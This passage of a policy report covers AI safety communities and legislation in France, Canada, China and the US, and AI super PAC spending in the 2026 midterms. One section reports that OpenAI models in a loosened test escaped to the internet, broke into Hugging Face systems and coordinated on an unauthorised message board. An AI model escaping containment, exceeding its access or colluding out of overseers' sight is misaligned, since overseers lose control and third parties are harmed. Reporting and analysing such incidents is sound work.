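| | France | Canada | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Students at ENS and effective altruists | Established AI researchers | Senior scientists and policy advisers |
| Who paid | Mostly foreign philanthropists, with some EU money for training | Canadian governments, later also foreign philanthropists | Mostly the state, through existing institutions; foreign donors for some dialogues |
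| Leading researchers | Bengio and Russell, from abroad | Bengio and Hinton | Yao, Zeng |
| State-backed body | INESIA, January 2025 | Canadian AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | CnAISDA, February 2025 |
| Best evidence of policy influence | Part in drafting the EU code, by CeSIA's own account | Advice to the government and Parliament; the AI bill died | Early warning thresholds in CnAISDA's launch document |

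Outside money was essential only in France, where the students had neither public institutes nor senior positions. China's association operated without a budget of its own, and Canada's institutes had public funding long before philanthropists took an interest in them.

A famous scientist seems to help most with getting people to listen. Canada had the most famous scientists and still has no AI law. France founded an institute even though its best-known AI scientist dismissed the fears that had inspired the first institutes. In China, Yao's standing probably protected colleagues who wanted to discuss catastrophic risk, but he also had help from Xue and Fu, who knew how to work with the government.

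All three governments wanted to take part in the new international network, and that explains their institutes better than anything the local communities did. The comparison can't show that a receptive government is necessary, because it doesn't include a country whose government was uninterested. A useful fourth case would be a country that had an active AI safety community but didn't take part in the Bletchley or Seoul summits. If its government founded an institute anyway, that would be much stronger evidence that the community was responsible.

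## The United States: research nonprofits and the bills they worked on

By McAleese's count, the United States has more staff working on AI policy and advocacy than any other country. Since January 2025 it has had a president who opposes binding rules for AI developers, so its safety groups have had a harder time than those whose governments already wanted an institute. Their work is easier to study, though, because American legislatures publish successive versions of a bill, showing which clauses changed or were removed before the final vote.

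### From research to lobbying

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest of these groups in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. He originally wanted to build superhuman AI quickly, but soon decided that making it safe was the harder problem. The institute spent years mostly on outreach and conferences, then turned mainly to mathematical research around 2013, when it took its present name. Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others started the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, and it first became known for conferences and for research grants funded by Elon Musk. Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, CHAI, opened in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, and like MIRI and FLI it did not begin as a lobbying organisation.

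Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022, the year he finished his doctorate at Berkeley. METR's team began testing models for dangerous abilities around the same time. Sneha Revanur started Encode in 2020, while she was in high school, to fight a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. Her first concern was bias, which much of the safety field leaves to AI ethics researchers.

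After ChatGPT came out, several of these groups turned to politics. MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of alignment research because its leaders thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time, as they explained in a January 2024 strategy update. The Center for AI Safety set up a 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in 2023, partly because a charity can do only limited lobbying. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which former congressman Brad Carson helped to found, was an advocacy group from the start. METR remained a research nonprofit, and its staff reach legislators mainly through test results and testimony.

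Legislators had also begun to write AI bills by then, and few had technical staff, so advocacy grew partly to meet their demand for help.

### SB 1047, from sponsors to veto

In California, an outside group can be a bill's official "sponsor". The sponsor brings the idea to a legislator or helps write the text, then lobbies for the bill, and the legislature names the sponsor in its analyses. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy.

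Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced the full text in February 2024. The bill required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The state Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1.

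Google, Meta, OpenAI and several venture capital firms opposed the bill, as did some of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They argued that it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their open models, drive start-ups out of the state, and regulate a matter that should be left to Congress. Wiener replied that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and that the leading companies had already promised to test such models. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill.

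In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. On 15 August a committee removed a planned state regulator and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Wiener said he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. The company then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

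Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold, so the size of the models covered can't have been his whole objection.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
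|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
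| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The disclosure duties remained, but those that could have delayed or stopped a model were dropped. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

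Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. After the veto, Newsom had asked a panel of experts for advice. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the panel recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener added detailed transparency rules to SB 53 the following month. The nonprofits had promoted similar clauses a year before the panel existed, so they can reasonably claim to have supplied the ideas. The panel probably made those ideas acceptable to the governor. It had also favoured outside checks on developers. The July text would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

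### What a changed clause can prove

A change in a bill's text proves that somebody influenced it, but identifying who did requires other records. The August 2024 amendments are unusually clear evidence of influence because Anthropic asked for specific changes, many of them were made within weeks, and the bill's author credited the company. The public record is weaker for the nonprofit sponsors because they contributed mainly before there was a published version to compare. Comparing their 2023 drafts with Wiener's outline would show which clauses came from them.

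A group can also influence a bill's text without changing the law. SB 1047 was vetoed, so its sponsors' influence on the text had no legal effect. A clause that does become law may only require what companies already do. Several developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to, so the law's main effect on those companies is that they can no longer quietly drop their frameworks. Published versions of a bill also miss some influence, such as when a lobbyist talks a legislator out of proposing an amendment.

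### New York's RAISE Act

In March 2025 Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act, which resembled SB 1047. Their bill went through two rounds of cuts.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside audit | Yes | No | No |
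| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | No |
| Reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | A share of training costs | $10 million, $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |
| Dedicated state office | No | No | Yes |

The sponsors made the first cuts while the bill was in the legislature. Governor Kathy Hochul secured a second round as a condition of signing it in December 2025, and the legislature passed the agreed changes in 2026. These changes replaced much of the text with language close to that of California's SB 53 and cut the fines by 90%. New York's law still differs from SB 53 in having a shorter reporting deadline and an office to oversee developers, which was added in the negotiations.

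Industry lobbying only partly explains why the second version of the bill dropped the audits, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*. Bores said that he and Gounardes, who wanted stricter audits, thought the audit section had become too weak and decided to save it for another bill. They did so partly because legislators elsewhere feared that a weak version would become the most that any state could ask for.

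### How bills travel between states

The legislators who advised Bores belonged to "Frontier AI Legislators", a private Signal group he had founded. Its nine members, all Democrats, came from seven states and included Wiener and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California. They share bill language and compare what lobbyists tell them. Bores noticed that the same lobbyists went from state to state and sometimes said different things. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, told Axios that the work could be isolating because often only one or two people in a state legislature lead on AI, and they face some of the world's largest companies.

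State lawmakers also exchange ideas outside the chat. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill with three of SB 53's numbers: 10²⁶ operations, $500 million in revenue and 15 days to report an incident. He wasn't in the chat, but Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that he and Priestley co-chair a task force on state AI policy run by Future Caucus, a network of younger lawmakers. He may have got the numbers through Priestley, but he could equally have taken them from the published law or from a nonprofit that works in several states. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state Senate.

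Similar laws don't have to come from one group of activists, because companies prefer to follow the same rules everywhere, and a governor who wants to limit conflict with them can point to a bill another governor has already signed. In New York, that pressure weakened the law and brought it closer to California's.

### The fight over a ban on state laws

All this work would have had little effect if Congress had stopped states from enforcing their AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on such laws. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the moratorium so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they regulated AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

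That margin overstates how strong the opposition had been two days earlier, when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for the use of people's voices and likenesses. She withdrew from the deal the next day. After it collapsed, senators had nothing to gain by voting for a provision that was going to lose.

Many groups had worked against the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter defending states' rights, and 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May. Child-safety groups warned that states would lose laws protecting children from chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Unions wanted states to remain free to regulate AI at work, and musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's law against cloning their voices. ARI, Encode and FLI opposed the moratorium because it would have blocked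 bills like SB 53 and RAISE.

Democrats held 47 seats and already opposed the moratorium, so its opponents needed at least four Republicans for a majority. Unions have much less influence with most Republican senators than Republican governors do. Blackburn said she withdrew from the compromise because it would let technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives, and she didn't mention catastrophic risk. Child-safety groups and musicians are therefore the most likely to have changed her mind. The AI safety groups helped to collect signatures and brief staff, and they may have kept the coalition together, but the public record doesn't show that they won over a decisive senator. On this evidence, the moratorium would probably have failed without the AI safety groups.

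The victory was also incomplete. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and again putting states' broadband money at risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The Hugging Face breach and the bills that followed

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its internal systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been running them in an internal cybersecurity test with some of their usual restrictions reduced, and they found a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's software and used it to reach the internet. They got into some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and obtained several service credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the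 models it hosts for the public.

House members introduced two bills about frontier AI on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and let the homeland security secretary order them to use it. The FRONTIER Act would require safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. The sponsors could move quickly because they already had the text. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) dates the posted draft of the first bill to 13 July, three days before the disclosure, though its headline wrongly implies that the bill was also introduced first.

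| Bill | Lead sponsors | When the text appeared |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat), Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Part of a public draft in June, introduced 23 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Draft dated 13 July, introduced 23 July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Introduced in September |

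This is the sequence that Kingdon's account predicts. The breach gave sponsors of the first two proposals a vivid reason to pass them, though it did not produce the proposals. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited the escape in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). FLI, ControlAI and ARI endorsed the Kill Switch Act in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It is unclear from the release whether any of them helped write the bill. The idea was at least two years old, since SB 1047 had also required a way to shut models down.

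Judging by its text, the FRONTIER Act owes even more to California. Like SB 53, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires a "frontier AI framework" and reports of "critical safety incidents". Both set the threshold for catastrophe at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Yet the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the state laws that the bill's preemption clause is meant to override. The nonprofits behind SB 53 therefore helped supply terms for a federal bill that could stop states from going further.

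Nonprofits also supplied evidence about the breach. In an independent review published on 26 August, METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. On 15 September ten House members, three of them Republicans, cited the review in a letter asking their leaders to move quickly on legislation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. The letter is good evidence that legislators used the research, but not that it changed their minds, because Trahan, Obernolte and Lieu all signed it and had introduced their bills a month before the review came out. The House then recessed until after the elections.

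Lawmakers' interest in meetings grew more visibly than the number of laws. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, used to struggle to get their attention. In an interview quoted by the blogger thezvi, he described a September meeting with one representative at which about six members stopped by to ask how much time was left and what they should do. Soon afterwards, METR's president and the head of Apollo Research testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI, where one senator reportedly asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI to improve itself. The blogger also credits *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, with persuading Casar of the danger before the breach. If so, MIRI helped recruit a sponsor for the proposed ban, though Sanders might well have found another partner in the House.

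This demand had causes other than the breach. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in early September and warned that the leading companies were building systems they couldn't control. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, describes a rush of proposals in the days after his warning, about seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. More than 1,300 computer scientists had also called for a slowdown, and an election was two months away. These events came so close together that nobody can say how much each mattered.

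Companies saw the same opportunity as the nonprofits. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it."

### Objections and replies

Much of the argument in Congress is about who should regulate AI. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses and might lead some services to leave a state. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

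Fiefia replied that states had acted because Congress hadn't. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but not child safety, deepfakes or fraud. He said of a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The small-business argument is also weak against the FRONTIER Act, whose main duties fall on developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years.

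Libertarians worry more about shutdown powers. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a president could use them against a company whose models produce content he dislikes. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern. To issue a final order, the commerce secretary would have to find in writing that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would expire after 90 days. A provisional order would require a preliminary finding and expire after 45 days. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could then go to court. But a 45-day suspension might seriously harm a company even if the company eventually won.

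Trump objects to regulation more generally, saying that the government already has enough power over AI companies and that new restrictions would help China. When Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, she said it would protect the public without slowing innovation. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the Kill Switch Act, went further and argued that control makes AI easier to sell and to trust, just as brakes let a car go fast. That may be true for a bank choosing a supplier, but it is a less convincing answer to Trump's point about China, because a developer could still lose months to an audit or an order that its Chinese rivals don't face.

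Other opponents question the campaigners' motives. Taylor Budowich, who leads a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said leaving Anthropic was his own decision. Even if safety groups had coordinated with him, that wouldn't show whether his warning was correct.

Some objections came from inside the safety community. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a research nonprofit, called the June draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) reports hearing from people involved in drafting bills that the licensed organisations that would check the largest developers might have to be for-profit companies, or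 refuse money from funders with ties to AI companies. Either rule could exclude METR. This account is second-hand and names no bill, but it shows why a nonprofit might care more about how a bill defines these organisations than about whether it passes. A ban on money from funders with such ties would at least address a real conflict of interest.

### Where the federal bills stand

Talks between Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a Senate bill had stalled before the elections. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that no committee would act before the elections. By early December Congress had passed none of the frontier AI bills, and any that it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will expire.

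*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, also won a seat in Congress. On 19 November, 26 House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus and cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason. Seven of them are Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026).

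On the same day Trahan published an outline of a new FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause has now taken three forms.

- In June the draft had a three-year preemption clause, which Bullock called sweeping.
- In July the bill barred new state duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports.
- In November the outline would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

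Critics of the June draft got much of what they wanted. Besides Bullock, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, had signed a letter against the freeze. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited researchers and civil society advocates with improving the bill between June and July. This supports their claim to influence, though he didn't name a group or a clause. The election explains the November change at least as well as their influence does, because Trahan no longer needs Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes.

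Even if every Democrat supports a bill, it needs four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks strong rules can't get that many votes today. He suggests attaching smaller measures to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill, and drafting stronger measures before another incident makes people want them.

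AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) found no consensus on what a final bill should contain or whether it should override state laws. Democratic leaders also haven't settled which committees will handle AI, so nonprofits with a draft to offer don't yet know whose staff will write the bill. Semafor reported in November that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

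## Election spending records in the 2026 US midterms

Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who wrote the frontier AI laws in New York and California, both ran for Congress in 2026. Public First, a network of political groups that wants stricter AI rules, spent money supporting both. Leading the Future, a rival network funded mainly by technology investors and OpenAI's president, spent more than $8 million against Bores. Bores lost his primary, while Wiener won a seat.

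The records of this spending are unusually precise because super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) who their larger donors are and how much they spend for or against each candidate. But the records can't show how people would have voted without the advertisements.

### How the two networks are built

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and followed the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (2026) reports that Fairshake's network spent more than $133 million in the 2024 elections and that its advertisements did not mention crypto. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that two former members of Congress, Democrat and ARI co-founder Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First later in 2025 to support candidates who want to regulate AI.

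The networks have almost the same structure.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC for Democratic candidates | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Super PAC for Republican candidates | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Leading the Future and Public First differ less on policy than their advertisements suggest. Both accept some rules for AI, according to an article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, and they disagree most about whether a federal law should override state laws. Leading the Future wants a single national standard, while Public First opposes a federal override, at least in the forms Congress has considered.

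Leading the Future's first FEC filing shows receipts of $50,310,579 between August and December 2025. By 14 October 2026 the total had reached $75.98 million, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, and $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. These donors gave about 99 per cent of the main committee's money.

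Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, making it harder to see where the money went. A watchdog group says this breaks the disclosure rules. The network also added a super PAC called Building the Future, which began advertising in mid-October. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Building the Future spent $2.51 million on one Senate race but had reported no income by the end of September, so voters could not learn from its filings who was paying.

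Public First is less open about its donors. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the end of September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic announced its gifts, but the nonprofit doesn't publish a list of its other donors. When a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing names the nonprofit but not its donors. In May, a forum post, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, could find no public source for the $3.48 million Public First's super PACs had spent. Later filings show gifts from Anthropic staff, including $1 million from its chief executive and co-founder, Dario Amodei.

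### What they spent

After the election, Bloomberg reported in an article carried by NDTV Profit that Public First had spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Public First's figure came from the group itself. FEC filings show lower totals for direct spending on federal candidates.

Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) puts spending by Leading the Future's Democratic super PAC at $18.79 million as of 1 December. Building the Future spent another $2.51 million. The Republican super PAC had spent $9.3 million by July, judging by the network's party totals on Citation Needed, a site that tracks political money. Together, these come to at least $30.6 million. Bloomberg's higher figure may include races for state office and advertisements by the nonprofit. It may also include transfers, since $47 million of the $52.2 million that the main committee had paid out by mid-October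 went to other committees. Adding a transfer to the advertising it later paid for counts the same money twice.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the other side's direct federal election spending at $44.4 million as of 6 November. This includes groups outside Public First, such as Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that tech workers and teachers' unions support. At least $18.6 million of the $63 million that Public First claims must therefore have gone on other things or been missing from the filings at that point. Gage's figure for the industry side, $27.9 million, is lower than the sum above, so her count was probably a little incomplete for both sides.

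*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on 14 October, reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates of both parties. This total overlaps heavily with Gage's, so the two shouldn't be added together. The individual donors include researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, and Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community. Eliosoff told Axios that he started giving after he saw the early fundraising of the industry-backed group Leading the Future, because he feared that politicians would be too frightened to speak about AI.

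### Safe seats and a Democratic wave

According to Bloomberg, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported won, with two races still undecided. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races. On these figures the industry's network looks much more successful, with a win rate of at least 85 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Public First.

A group can get a high win rate by picking candidates who were going to win anyway. Suppose a super PAC supports 40 candidates who each have a 98 per cent chance of winning and 8 who each have a 25 per cent chance. It can expect about 41 of the 48 to win even if its advertisements don't change any votes.

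Leading the Future supported Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both frontrunners for Republican Senate nominations in solidly Republican states, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. The Intercept investigation *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

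The wave of support for Democrats explains much of the rest. Daily Kos' *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke* puts the party's final total at 260 House seats, after a recount in Minnesota. The next table takes the general-election results that Gage names and sorts them by party as well as by network. It leaves out the safe seats for Leading the Future.

| Candidates | Network | Won | Lost |
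|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Public First | 4 | 0 |
| Democrats | Leading the Future | 1 | 0 |
| Republicans | Public First | 1 | 4 |
| Republicans | Leading the Future | 0 | 3 |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. A candidate's party predicts these results far better than which network paid for the advertisements. In Florida's 25th District, the networks supported opposing candidates, and the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat the Republican whom Public First backed.

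Leading the Future's worst defeat was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Republican senator Darline Graham lost there despite more than $4 million from the network, although she might have lost by more without it. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline".

Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, opposed ten candidates between them in the general election, all of whom lost. Gage warns against reading much into this, because most of them were Republicans. The exception is Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Think Big had endorsed but not funded. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against him, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A national swing towards Democrats can't explain his loss, so it is better evidence that the spending mattered than the other nine defeats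 together. It is still only one race, and he may have had other weaknesses.

### The race that Alex Bores lost

In October 2025, Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in the middle of Manhattan. The seat is so safe for Democrats that the primary would in effect decide the election. When Leading the Future picked him as its first target that November, he wasn't close to being the frontrunner, according to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025).

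Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores, or 43 per cent of its candidate spending. Bloomberg reports that Public First spent $15 million to support him. Sledge's analysis of the filings gives a combined total of $21.3 million for both networks, which would leave about $13 million for Public First. By either figure, Public First spent over one and a half times as much as Think Big, but Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June.

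The final result can't show whether Leading the Future's attacks beat Bores, because both sides were advertising to the same voters at the same time. He started well behind, and may have lost because Democrats in Manhattan preferred Lasher. The attacks may even have helped him. According to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an NPR report from the eve of the vote, the heavy advertising seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field. Polls from before and after each round of advertisements could help narrow down the attacks' effect.

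The attack on Bores was probably also meant to warn other politicians. If the warning had worked, members of Congress would likely have become more cautious about AI bills after June. But exactly a month after the primary, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Hugging Face breach had come to light a week earlier, so members may have feared the super PAC but felt more pressure to respond to the breach. Leading the Future had also supported Obernolte in his primary, and his bill would have overridden some state laws, which the network wanted.

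Bloomberg reports that OpenAI employees protested after Bores lost the race and that Brockman then backed out of giving the network a further $25 million. If he backed out because of the protest, the network lost three times as much as it had spent against Bores.

### The races that Wiener and Rutinel won

Public First also supported Wiener in San Francisco and, in Colorado's 8th District, Manny Rutinel, who had written the state's AI law. Both will sit in the next Congress and know more about AI legislation than most of its members.

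Neither these wins nor Bores's loss proves much about Public First's influence. Wiener was a well-known state senator in a city where Democrats nearly always win. Rutinel's district is one of the most evenly divided in the country, where outside money and a Democratic wave each have the best chance of deciding a race. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Rutinel made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign. His win shows that a candidate can run on AI regulation in a swing district and win, which other candidates will have noticed.

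Public First has a stronger claim in North Carolina, where Valerie Foushee narrowly won her Democratic primary in March with more than $1.6 million in support from one of its super PACs. The race was close enough that even a small effect could have decided it. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so her defeat would have removed an experienced member. But her challenger was a progressive who might have voted for much the same rules, so the money may have made little difference to policy even if it decided the seat.

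### What research on campaign spending finds

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a super PAC's money can decide who wins a close race and how the winner later votes. Political scientists have found that campaign spending sways voters less than campaigners usually assume. In a 1994 study, the economist Steven Levitt compared repeat House races between the same two candidates, so that their talents and reputations would largely cancel out. He found that extra spending by either side made very little difference.

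In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments, in which campaigns contacted some voters and left a comparable group alone. Their best estimate of the average effect of this contact on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They found effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't just choose their party. Most of the experiments tested visits, phone calls and mail, but AI super PACs also bought a lot of television and online advertising.

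If these findings hold for AI money, it was more likely to change the results of primaries than of most races in November. The networks seem to have acted on this, since they spent $50.7 million on primaries. But some primary margins were too wide for the money to explain. Al Olszewski, who lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points, told the Los Angeles Times in *'I got crushed'* (2026) that he couldn't compete with the $877,000 a super PAC had spent to support his opponent.

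Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee their vote in Congress. Think Big spent $1.13 million supporting Ben McAdams of Utah, who then called for federal guardrails. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

Spending on safe seats may still buy access. AI bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Leading the Future's donors need only 41 senators to block one they dislike. Friendly relations with members who were sure to win could be worth more to them than a few upsets. A researcher could test this in the next Congress by comparing the votes of members the network supported with those of similar members it ignored, accounting for the views members already held. For example, Andy Barr, a Senate candidate in Kentucky whom the network backed, had said publicly in March that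 he wanted a federal law to override state ones.

### What voters said about AI

Americans have favoured AI rules for some time. In a Gallup poll that Gold reported in late 2025, 80 per cent of US adults wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The question is fairly demanding because it mentions a drawback, though the word "maintain" suggests that such rules already exist. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) that 58 per cent of adults in a Pew Research Center poll worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI.

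Neither question measured whether AI would change anyone's vote. NBC's exit poll came closer because it surveyed people who had just voted. Two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. The second figure is hard to interpret because voters can call many issues "major" and because it combines AI with data centres, which many people oppose over electricity bills and water use. Days before the election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted that AI still didn't rank high in polls among the issues that decided votes.

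Local votes show concern about data centres more clearly. By Gage's count, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A member of Congress who sees data centres and audits of frontier models in the same polling summary may treat them as one issue, although voting to keep a data centre out of a town is not the same as voting for audits.

The campaigns are weak evidence of what voters wanted on AI, because many of the advertisements were about other subjects. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised McAdams in Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement in Texas described Chris Gober, whom Leading the Future also supported, as a "MAGA warrior".

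### Whether Anthropic's money serves Anthropic

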